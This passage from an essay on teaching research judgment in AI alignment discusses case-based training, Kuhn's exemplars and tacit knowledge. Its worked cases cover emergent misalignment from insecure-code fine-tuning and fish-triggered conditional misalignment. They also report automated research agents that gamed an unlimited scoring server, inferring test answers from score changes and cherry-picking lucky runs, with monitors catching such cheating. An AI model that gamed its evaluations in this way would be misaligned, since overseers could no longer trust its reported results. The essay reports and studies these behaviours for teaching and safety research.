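Tong and colleagues still found gains of 8 to 12 points when they compared papers on similar topics or from the same institution, so the models were not relying only on famous names or popular subjects. But citations measure a paper's influence, not whether it is right. Researchers may cite a flawed paper for years because they are correcting it.

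*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained language models using the standing of the journal that published each study. In management research, the models read 120 short pitches with the methods and results removed, and sorted them into four tiers. The best trained model scored 59.2%, compared with 25% for guessing and 41.6% for the majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members. A panel of 174 junior researchers scored 40.8%, and neither seniority nor familiarity with the topic predicted accuracy.

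The editors were at a disadvantage, since they normally see the whole paper. Sorting pitches into four tiers may also make the training look more helpful than it was. When Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose the better of two pitches, it was right 76% of the time before training and 84% after. Much of what the models learned may therefore have been where to draw the lines between tiers. The editors also agreed much more on the order of the pitches than on their tiers. Teachers may get more useful answers by asking learners to compare two projects than to grade one.

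*IdeaTaste* had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write proposals, without training them on past results. The team then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. The models matched the human papers' ideas only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which documents came from models, rated proposals with no human counterpart less likely to succeed than proposals with one (47 against 54 out of 100). This suggests that resemblance to human work is somewhat related to quality. But Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals most resembled human papers, received the lowest ratings.

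Scoring forecasts by resemblance can also reward vagueness. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that one model that outperformed GPT-4.1 also made broader forecasts, though they could not tell how much this contributed to its better performance. A forecast that "someone will study deception in agents" is more likely to come true than a forecast of a particular experiment, but it helps a researcher less in deciding what to do.

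Suppose one alignment project develops a training method that makes models defer less to users, and another shows that the usual test for deference counts errors caused by ignorance as flattery. A benchmark label can reward the first project but gives the second no score, even though the second might show that the first project's improvement wasn't real. Citations could favour either, depending on which one other researchers use. A resemblance label favours whichever project is closer to what the community does next. Anyone who builds an answer key from one of these labels also chooses which judgment learners will practise.

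### Could models write cases or coach learners?

Models can already turn papers into thousands of short comparisons, but people need to check them. Wen and colleagues' students found mistakes, including results that the model had reversed by treating a high score as good when lower was better. A learner given one of these reversed results would practise making the wrong choice.

Records of automated research could provide better material for teaching cases than papers do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents' logs include the failed attempts that papers usually leave out. A case writer could stop a log just before an experiment, ask learners to predict the result, and then show it. Agents could also carry out an option that was rejected. So far,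 though, such logs mostly cover problems where a computer can score the answer.

Coaching is harder, because a coach has to judge whatever the learner proposes. The best model in TASTE matched safety researchers' preferences only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues' system may be more accurate at predicting benchmark results, but they describe it as a black box, so learners can't use it to find out what they missed. Learners can always get a reason from a general chatbot, but they may not notice when it is a bad one.

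A coach could give verdicts only when it is confident. Gong and colleagues' trained models averaged 95% accuracy on the 10% of pitches they were most confident about. But this would probably leave out most of the hard cases, just as filtering did in TASTE. It would also require a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy, and GPT-5.5 was severely overconfident on the same pitches.

Learners could also practise recognizing which results they can predict. Experts in *SciPredict* (2026) correctly predicted only about 20% of experimental outcomes in the natural sciences. But they were right 80% of the time on questions they had rated most predictable and 5% of the time on those they had rated least predictable. A program with no research judgment of its own could record a learner's prediction and confidence before revealing a known result, then show how often the learner was right at each level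 of confidence.

People might also use a model to generate questions about a result, such as what else could explain it or which control is missing. These questions can help even when the model can't give the best answer. None of these studies tested whether this or any other form of coaching improves people's decisions.

### Is human judgment still worth training?

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours to devise fixes for alignment failures. They had an average of two and a half years' experience, and all had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

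On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. The comparison favors Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in a run and kept the best, while the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. The scoring was also hard on untested ideas, because a method got zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

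Another result from the study challenges the teaching of judgment more seriously, because experienced researchers' sense of where to start made no measurable difference on these problems. The 30 runs that Anthropic started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which Claude chose its own direction.

The earlier weak-to-strong experiment supports the same conclusion. Claude's agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods. The agents also succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that trying enough ideas might make up for a lack of taste. If an agent can easily test 150 methods, a person has little reason to spend a year learning to predict which one will work best.

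This argument depends on a score that people can trust. The agents' best weak-to-strong method made no significant difference when the team tried it on a production model. Agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, some found the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had to recognize that scores obtained this way were worthless.

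Anthropic therefore expects that the main difficulty may shift from proposing ideas to making sure experiments are sound enough to trust. In the August study, people still chose the failures and checked the benchmarks. The paper version, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in such research, people and agents could miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

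Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that judgment becomes more valuable as experiments become easier to run, because someone still has to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. In March 2026, Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace people at this within 18 months. Even if that is right, the forecast extends only to September 2027. If models caught up soon afterwards, a course that takes a year to develop might be useful only briefly.

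The need for human judgment also doesn't prove that a course can improve it. The argument for training seems strongest for designing and checking evaluations, where people are still needed and later tests can expose a mistake. It is much weaker for predicting which method will score highest, because agents can find that out by trying the methods. A useful case might show learners an agent's near-perfect score and ask what they would check before believing it. They would then learn that the agent had extracted the answers from the scoring system.

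## Can a young field teach by example without teaching conformity?

A case about an AI agent that extracted the answers from its scoring system is easy to teach, because everyone agrees the score was worthless. Alignment researchers agree much less about which projects are worth doing, so a course on choosing projects might mainly pass on its authors' opinions. But students in older sciences also learn from examples their teachers chose, and the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought they could hardly become scientists any other way.

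### Seeing a new problem as an old one

In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn called these examples exemplars, the solved problems that students meet in laboratories, in exams and at the ends of textbook chapters, and later in journals. He argued that beginners learn what a theory means by working through such problems. Philosophers had generally supposed that students first learn the theory and some rules for applying it, and that the problems only provide practice.

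His main example was Newton's second law, *f* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration). For a falling stone, the force is the stone's whole weight, *mg*. For a pendulum, it is only the part of the weight that pulls along the arc, *mg* sin θ. A student can't work out from *f* = *ma* alone which forces to count. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then couldn't solve the problems at the end. They usually get unstuck by noticing that a problem resembles one they have already solved.

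Scientists work this way too. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simpler ones, and Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. One law covers all three problems: "Actual descent equals potential ascent." As Kuhn points out, those words would mean little to someone who had never seen the problems.

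"Check that the model knows the right answer" is a similar rule. It sounds obvious, but a researcher has to recognize when it applies, and it applies in situations that look quite different, such as when a model flatters its users and when a model hides what it knows about chemistry. Kuhn's account therefore supports teaching with several cases at a time. In *Thomas Kuhn*, a historian who studied under him recalls learning that people pick up the deepest parts of a field by comparing concrete instances. But Kuhn was describing how scientists learn, and he had no experiment to show that they learn faster this way.

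### Which problems has alignment solved?

Kuhn described what students acquire from exemplars as the "tested and shared possessions" of a successful group, not merely personal intuition. Physics students all learn the inclined plane problem, for example, and no physicist disputes the solution.

Alignment researchers have few solutions of that kind. They often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods for making progress (*Pre-paradigmatic*). But Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, does have a paradigm, which has gone through two "waves" and recently entered a crisis. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* is more pessimistic, pointing out that popular interpretability techniques fail to reveal the structure of a microprocessor,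 which engineers understand completely.

Either view creates a problem for teachers. If the field has no paradigm, nobody can say which results belong in the textbook. If Sharkey is right, cases built from the field's best-known results would teach newcomers to see problems in a way that experienced researchers are starting to doubt.

The difficulty is smaller for decisions that alignment shares with other sciences. Statisticians agree on why twelve tests produce more false alarms than one, so a solved case about multiple testing can serve as an exemplar. A case about choosing a research agenda can only show what somebody tried and why, and the teacher should present it that way.

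### What papers leave out

Kuhn used the chemist Michael Polanyi's phrase "tacit knowledge" for what scientists learn by doing science rather than from rules. If research judgment is largely tacit, written cases may miss the most important part of it.

The best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody who had worked in one, and even then their first attempt often failed.

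One reason for the failures, Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), was that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Builders could also worry about details that didn't matter. Those at one laboratory could not machine their electrodes to the precise curve they thought they needed, while another laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

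Yet the advice to keep the wire short is easy to write down. The experts left it out because they didn't know it mattered. They also left some things out on purpose, because the laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins believed that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to write down. His laser study better supports a weaker claim, that scientists leave out much of what others need.

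The missing details can be odd. A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), reports that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire. In a passage that Nintil quotes, a Russian experimenter greases a fine thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin.

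Contact with experts doesn't always help either. Nintil also describes Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons. Making it again decades later took years and millions of dollars. The new team had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project, but none of those people had known that a certain impurity was essential.

### Could a better record carry the skill?

The obvious reply is to record more about how research is done. Collins suggested that scientists report how hard a result was to get, for example that it took 17 months and about 165 runs. An alignment researcher could also write down the options at each decision and the reasons for choosing one, ideally at the time, before knowing the result, and later add what happened next.

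Raw material may contain details that the researcher didn't notice and so couldn't include in the written reasons. A photograph of a working laser would have shown the frame around the capacitor, even if the photographer thought it unimportant. Early plots, failed runs and messages between colleagues could preserve such details in a case, though they would add to the reading.

Collins found a case that could have tested whether a detailed written record is enough to build the laser. An American university laboratory set out to build one version from an unusually detailed article, which gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. But the builders first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call, so even success would not have shown that the article was enough.

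A cleaner test would randomly assign newcomers to study a researcher's recorded decisions and reasons, to spend the same number of hours with that researcher, or to read the finished papers. All three groups would then make decisions drawn from other projects whose results are known. If those who studied the records did about as well as those who met the researcher, most of what a short apprenticeship teaches could be written down. If those who studied the records did no better than those who read the papers, the extra detail would not be worth collecting.

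The test needs decisions that can clearly be judged right or wrong. A TEA laser was easy to check, because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins studied gravitational-wave detectors, he found physicists arguing about whether a detector worked, because they disagreed about whether it should be detecting anything. Choosing a research agenda in alignment is often more like judging a gravitational-wave detector, so the test should start with clearer choices, such as which control to run.

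### When everyone learns the same lesson

Even if records teach judgment well, they may teach too much of one person's judgment. In *The Kuhnian Strawman*, Kindi quotes the sociologist Barry Barnes, who summed up the stereotype of Kuhn's science as "long periods of dreary conformity" with brief outbreaks of irrational deviance. Exemplars do teach people to see problems alike, which is dangerous if the shared view is wrong.

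Christian Szegedy said in *Research Taste Exercises* that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors. He added that defying conventional wisdom takes less skill than being ahead of everyone else, but more courage. Another respondent, Sergey Gorbunov, told students not to listen to established researchers at all, then conceded that students could use this advice as a reason to ignore it. A popular course with a blind spot could mislead most of the people entering a field, far more than the few students a mentor might mislead each year.

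The philosopher Kevin Zollman used simulations to study how a community can agree too soon. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the basic version. Each simulated researcher repeatedly uses whichever of two methods seems better, and sees both their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A works half the time. Four researchers know that a newer method, B, works either 60% or 40% of the time, but not which. It actually works 60% of the time. Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that B is better, and Ben thinks there is a 60% chance, so they use B. Carla puts the chance at 40% and Dev at 30%, so they use A. Each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

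Ana and Ben try B ten times each. Ana is unlucky and gets three successes, while Ben gets five. Their combined eight successes and twelve failures divide the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. If everyone sees every result, Ana's confidence in B falls from 70% to 32% and Ben's from 60% to 23%. All four now use A. Using A gives them no evidence about B, so they never discover their mistake.

Now suppose Ana and Ben don't see each other's results, but Carla and Dev see both. Ana gives up on B, but Ben's five successes and five failures cancel out, so he keeps trying it. If his next forty trials include the expected 24 successes, Carla and Dev will both prefer B by then, and Ana can learn from their results. The chance that everyone abandons B after the first round is about 6% when all four share their results, and less than 1% when Ana and Ben don't see each other's.

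More data would also help. If Ana and Ben had each run 100 trials, the chance of everyone abandoning B after the first round would be only about 0.1%, even with full sharing. Rosenstock and colleagues found that limiting communication helps only when researchers are few, batches of data are small and the methods are almost equally good, as in Zollman's simulations, where the success rates were 50% and 50.1%. On easier problems, limiting communication just slowed learning.

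Choosing a direction in alignment may be one of the hard problems, since researchers have few finished projects to learn from. But Zollman's simulated researchers can always tell a success from a failure, which alignment researchers often can't. And unlike a communication network, a course can change what people believe before they have collected any data.

Zollman illustrated the danger with stomach ulcers, which are mostly caused by a bacterium. In 1954, Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuited to detecting the one that causes ulcers. In the usual account, his study persuaded researchers to drop the bacterial theory for about thirty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before the study and concluded that researchers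 had already abandoned the theory. They suspect that other examples of harm from too much communication will be hard to find. Zollman's simulations therefore show how early agreement could mislead a field, but they do not show that this happens often.

### Teaching the disagreement

Kuhn thought science needs some disagreement about what to pursue. Einstein found an inconsistency in early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary work to resolve it. If every scientist treated each anomaly as a crisis, research would stop, and if no one ever did, there would be few or no revolutions.

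The same reasoning applies to choosing projects. Suppose one research direction has a 60% chance of being sound and another has a 40% chance, independently of the first. A learner asked to pick the better bet should pick the first. But if two teams both choose it, there is a 60% chance that at least one is working on something sound, compared with 76% if each team takes a different direction. A course that trained everyone to choose the better bet could therefore leave the field worse off.

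One remedy is to print rival experts' reasons side by side, as ShadowBox does with minority views that its experts can't resolve. Kuhn thought that members of opposing scientific groups could learn to translate each other's views and, in time, predict very well what the others would say. A teacher could ask learners to predict what each of two experts would choose in a new case, and why. This task has a right answer, and learners can find it without agreeing with either expert. Chris Olah suggests a similar exercise, in which researchers state the strongest version of a neighbouring school's view and then explain why they agree or disagree.

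Learners may recite both positions without considering either. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) found a similar problem in groups of language models. Temporary dissent helped groups of GPT-4o mini, but helped groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the models revised their beliefs as well as their answers. People may behave differently, but a teacher can at least ask learners what evidence would change their minds.

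A course should also include cases in which the consensus was wrong. The inventors of the TEA laser kept going despite written and verbal assurances that it couldn't work, and a journal then rejected their first article because the referee didn't find it particularly interesting. The ulcer story would also make a good case, but only if the course teaches its full history. Before Palmer's study, other researchers had failed to reproduce claims that particular bacteria caused ulcers, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. A learner who knows this may find it reasonable that researchers trusted the study, whereas the popular version teaches only that they shouldn't have.

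A course also needs cases in which the rebel was wrong. Kuhn observed that most proposals for new theories turn out to be wrong, and a course that covered only vindicated rebels would repeat the survivorship bias that Olah saw in Szegedy's advice. In the 1960s, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but nobody ever confirmed his result. If learners read about Weber and the laser's inventors without knowing how either story ended, they have to judge the evidence instead of siding with the rebel by default.

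Finally, teachers should not grade contested cases for agreement with an expert, because experts often disagree. Teachers can still mark whether a learner misread the evidence or ignored a serious objection, and can grade the learner's choice in cases that later experiments have settled. However, learners will get weaker feedback on choosing problems, where they already get the least feedback.

Learners may still copy the experts if they know which answer comes from someone famous. Hiding the names until learners have chosen would help. A teacher could also compare the spread of choices on contested cases before and after the course. If a class starts evenly divided and ends almost unanimous, without seeing new evidence about which option is better, the course has probably taught its authors' preferences.

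## What would a good alignment hard case contain?

A good case puts the learner in a researcher's position, with what the researcher knew and no hint of what happened next. The learner would meet its seven parts in this order:

1. What the researcher knew at the time, including the failed runs and doubts that a finished paper leaves out.
2. The decision point, with the time and money available, because the best next step with two days left may differ from the best one with two months left.
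3. Three to five options that competent people might choose. Learners write down an idea of their own before they see the list.
4. The learner's written choice, with a reason and a probability for some result that can be checked, such as "70% that the effect disappears".
5. Experts' reasons, including the minority's.
6. The outcome, if there is one.
7. A contrasting case, which looks similar but turns out differently.

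A good case would present the experts' reasons before the outcome, so that learners weigh the arguments without knowing who turned out to be right. Beginners may need to study a solved case first.

Learners get more feedback from giving a probability than from just making a choice. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance that an effect will disappear scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One score means little, but an average over fifty cases is more informative.

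### Three kinds of answer key

Some cases have a known outcome because somebody ran the experiment. These cases teach learners to predict results and notice missing controls. The outcome can also prove the experts wrong, but it can't show whether the question was worth asking.

Other cases need an expert panel, for example when a team had to choose between two projects and carried out only one. Learners can see from the panel's reasons what experienced people look for. The panel's verdict is weaker evidence, since reviewers disagree so much that it may take about ten of them to get a reliable average.

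In a contested case, informed people still disagree after seeing all the evidence. One example is whether methods for detecting deception in today's models will work on much more capable ones. The answer key for such a case gives the rival arguments but no verdict, so learners can practise stating each side fairly without having to adopt the teacher's opinion.

One case can use different kinds of answer key for different questions, as the insecure-code case below does. Learners should know which kind each question uses, or they may mistake an expert's opinion for a fact.

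### Two studies that built similar items

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a test based on its own researchers' work with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

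These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Suppose a model and a researcher each pick a sound next step 80% of the time, independently of each other. If we look only at moments when the researcher picked badly, the model will still pick well in 80% of them and seem far better. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's move only about 20% of the time.

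The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, although each figure is uncertain by about nine points. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess what the results would have been.

Learners would know in advance that something was wrong if a course contained only wrong turns, just as they would if it contained only engineering failures. Case writers should therefore include about as many strong moves as wrong turns.

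Another 2026 experiment built its items from four published alignment papers. An AI model divided each paper into separate claims and hid all but the main one. Seven models proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments at a time, and an AI judge checked which hidden claims the proposals matched. Together, the models found all eight hidden claims in a paper about teaching models values from a written specification, but only two of seven in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

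That paper's main finding was that models trained on a mixture of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes misbehaved only when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The five claims that no model found were about a different technique, inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable. The models did propose sensible alternatives, such as reversing the data so that the recipes without fish were the poisonous ones. There are many sound ways to follow up a finding, and a paper takes only one of them, so failing to match it isn't necessarily poor judgment.

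A reader who was building a similar test noticed that the results wrongly listed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorized a paper from December 2025. The experimenter had checked for memorization by asking the models whether they recognized each paper, and agreed that this was a poor check. The reader didn't think the error invalidated the main results, but worried about the small samples, the limited number of papers and whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability.

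The reader also doubted that most research has a clear main finding followed by predictable supporting experiments. For some papers, researchers could justify many different next steps, which makes proposals hard to grade. The reader's own test therefore focuses on experiments needed to believe the main claim. Case writers should probably do the same, because "Which control is missing?" has a better-defined answer than "What did the authors do next?"

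### A model trained on insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence to someone who wanted quick money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48.

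The case would stop here, before the learner hears about any controls. The team can run one more test this week. Which rival explanation should it test? Learners would write down their own idea before seeing the first two columns of this table.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any training on code has this effect | Same requests, secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Insecure code has this effect, whatever the reason for writing it | Same code, but users ask for it for a legitimate purpose such as a class | No broad misalignment on the standard questions |
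| Training damaged the model's general abilities | Standard ability tests | Little decline, but on a limited set of tests |
| The model has just stopped refusing harmful requests | Openly harmful requests | Little change in a later experiment |
| The scoring creates or exaggerates the effect | Same answers, different AI judges and cut-offs | Between 3.7% and 12.9% misaligned in a later experiment |

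Experts could reasonably disagree about where to start. One might rescore the answers first, since that requires no training and checks that there is an effect to explain. Another might start by training the model on secure code, because if that also makes it misbehave, the security flaws aren't the cause. A third might change the users' requests, since this keeps the assistant's answers the same and varies only the apparent reason for them. A learner who agrees with the third might write down a 65% chance that the misalignment mostly disappears.

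Learners may also think of a test that isn't in the table, such as training a model on data that is odd but harmless. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who did the re-scoring in *Position*, trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences. About 6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, so odd training data can produce some of the effect even when nothing in it is harmful.

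In 2025, the learner's 65% forecast would have counted as correct. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for insecure code for a class, the assistant can provide it without having bad intentions. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same classroom data, the model behaved well only on the standard questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code behaved well on both sets of questions.

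Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast on a smaller model. Versions trained on the classroom data gave 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for versions trained on plain insecure code. The answer key therefore needs to include a date and the model and questions that the forecast was about.

At a second decision point, students could try to explain why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes this question as still contested, so the answer key needs to treat it as contested too.

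One explanation is that the training strengthens a malicious persona that the model already learned from its original training text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in other models to web documents about villains and domination.

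Nadaf identified a persona-related structure in a model before fine-tuning and removed it throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have kept the model from learning that behaviour, not just from generalising it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They argue that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each test prompt and the training data in the model's internal representations. Prompts farther from the data tended to get less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This pattern did not appear when they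 told a model to play an evil persona instead of fine-tuning it. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when they rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content.

Someone who favours the persona explanation could reply that a persona may appear only in certain contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so nobody has compared them fairly. A good answer would propose an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. A teacher can check this without deciding which explanation is right.

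*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides the contrasting case. The same team also ran the test with harmful requests in the table. They trained a model on risky financial advice until it became misaligned, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and training on more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

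In both cases, a little training has a surprisingly large effect, and a learner has to ask which property of the data caused it. The secure-code control showed that training on code was not enough to explain emergent misalignment. Matching the lengths showed that differences in length accounted for much of the apparent cure.

### An automated method with a near-perfect score

The second case is about the weak-to-strong experiment, in which Claude's agents used a weaker model to train a stronger one. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

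PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after the weak model has taught it, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. For example, if the student is 79.4%, the teacher 60% and the ceiling 80% (invented numbers), the PGR is 19.4 / 20 = 0.97.

The learner reads that two researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and that the agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents never had the test answers, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The team now has to decide what to check before it trusts the result:

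- read the agents' code and logs;
- score the method once on new questions of the same kind;
- try it on different tasks, such as mathematics and coding;
- try it on a production model.

Learners choose one and explain why. They also give separate probabilities that the agents' best method will beat the researchers' best on mathematics, that it will do so on coding, and that one of the agents' leading methods will significantly improve a production model.

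The most important clue is the unlimited scoring. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.50, but its score varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 depending on the random numbers used in training. The best of 20 runs will score about 0.69 on average, though the method is no better. Wen and colleagues caught agents going further by picking the luckiest model, using it to train the next generation, and repeating. Scoring the method once on new questions would expose both the lucky scores and the agents' trick of working out test answers from changes in the score.

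Testing on new questions may not reveal a shortcut that also works on those questions. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents grouped solutions by the AI model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually correct. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on such patterns also scored well on their harder test questions. One expert might therefore read the code first, then try different tasks, and test the production model last. Another might start with a small production trial because it would answer the question the team cares about most.

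On the other tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding. Anthropic says the coding score was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 for mathematics but lowered coding performance. The production trial, on Claude Sonnet 4, showed a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues' technical account says it had scored 0.78. A case writer should therefore not claim that the method that scored 0.97 failed in production. The method in the trial relied on the strong model's own preferences between answers, which were too weak on the production data to help. The team had tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences and suspected that a better one might have worked.

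A learner who gave probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60% would have Brier scores of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36. The last is poor, but one failed trial doesn't prove that 60% was unreasonable.

For contrast, learners could read about the August 2026 study in which Claude tried to fix ten kinds of alignment failure. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on tests Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked directly on an early version of Opus 4.8 for 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model.

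Someone who concluded from the first experiment that automated results don't transfer would get this case wrong. The safeguards were also different, since a monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran. Anthropic still found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

### Hindsight, outcome and publication bias

Hindsight bias makes a known result seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Those who learned how it ended rated that ending as more likely than others did, even when asked to judge as if they didn't know it. A case writer who knows that the safe answers were too long may mention their length in the second paragraph and leave out ten other details that seemed just as important at the time.

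To guard against this, writers can work from dated notes, logs and messages, then give a draft to a few researchers who don't know the result. If nearly all of them confidently predict the result, the case either gives the answer away or wasn't hard to begin with.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform heart surgery with an 8% risk of death. People rated the choice more highly when the patient survived than when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. In the weak-to-strong case, a learner might call the production trial a mistake because it failed, although it was a reasonable way to find out whether the method was useful.

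Experts should rate the options and write down their reasons before they learn the outcome, and teachers should mark students' reasoning separately from their forecasts. A collection also needs some cases where a sensible choice failed and some where a careless one succeeded.

Publication bias, the tendency to publish successes more readily than failures, affects which decisions become cases. If nine out of ten surprising leads come to nothing but most published cases describe the one that succeeded, learners will become too willing to pursue surprising leads.

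A better method is to choose which decisions to write about before looking at their results. For example, a writer could list every project a group started in one quarter, including the abandoned ones, and draw ten at random. Groups may not want to publish their failures, so writers might have to remove names or wait a year.

### How many hours does a case take to write?

These figures are rough guesses for an experienced researcher working from good records. The first column assumes three experts and a known outcome, and the second assumes ten experts and a contested question.

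| Task | Known outcome | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the decision and read the sources | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Reconstruct what people knew at the time | 5 | 5 |
| Write the account and the options | 6 | 6 |
| Experts answer and give reasons | 3 | 10 |
| Summarize their reasons | 2 | 5 |
| Check the outcome or later evidence | 3 | 4 |
| Try the case on readers and revise it | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 45 |

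Preparing fifty cases, half of each kind, would take 1,875 hours, about a year of full-time work. Sixty learners spending 40 minutes on each case would get 2,000 hours of practice in total. AI models could shorten the reading and draft the options, but someone would have to check every date and number against the sources.

The cases would also need upkeep. The insecure-code case needed a new answer key just over a year after the original discovery. Two hours of upkeep per case would add 100 hours a year, and a new experiment could still make a case outdated the week after someone checked it.

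## How could one tell whether the cases worked?

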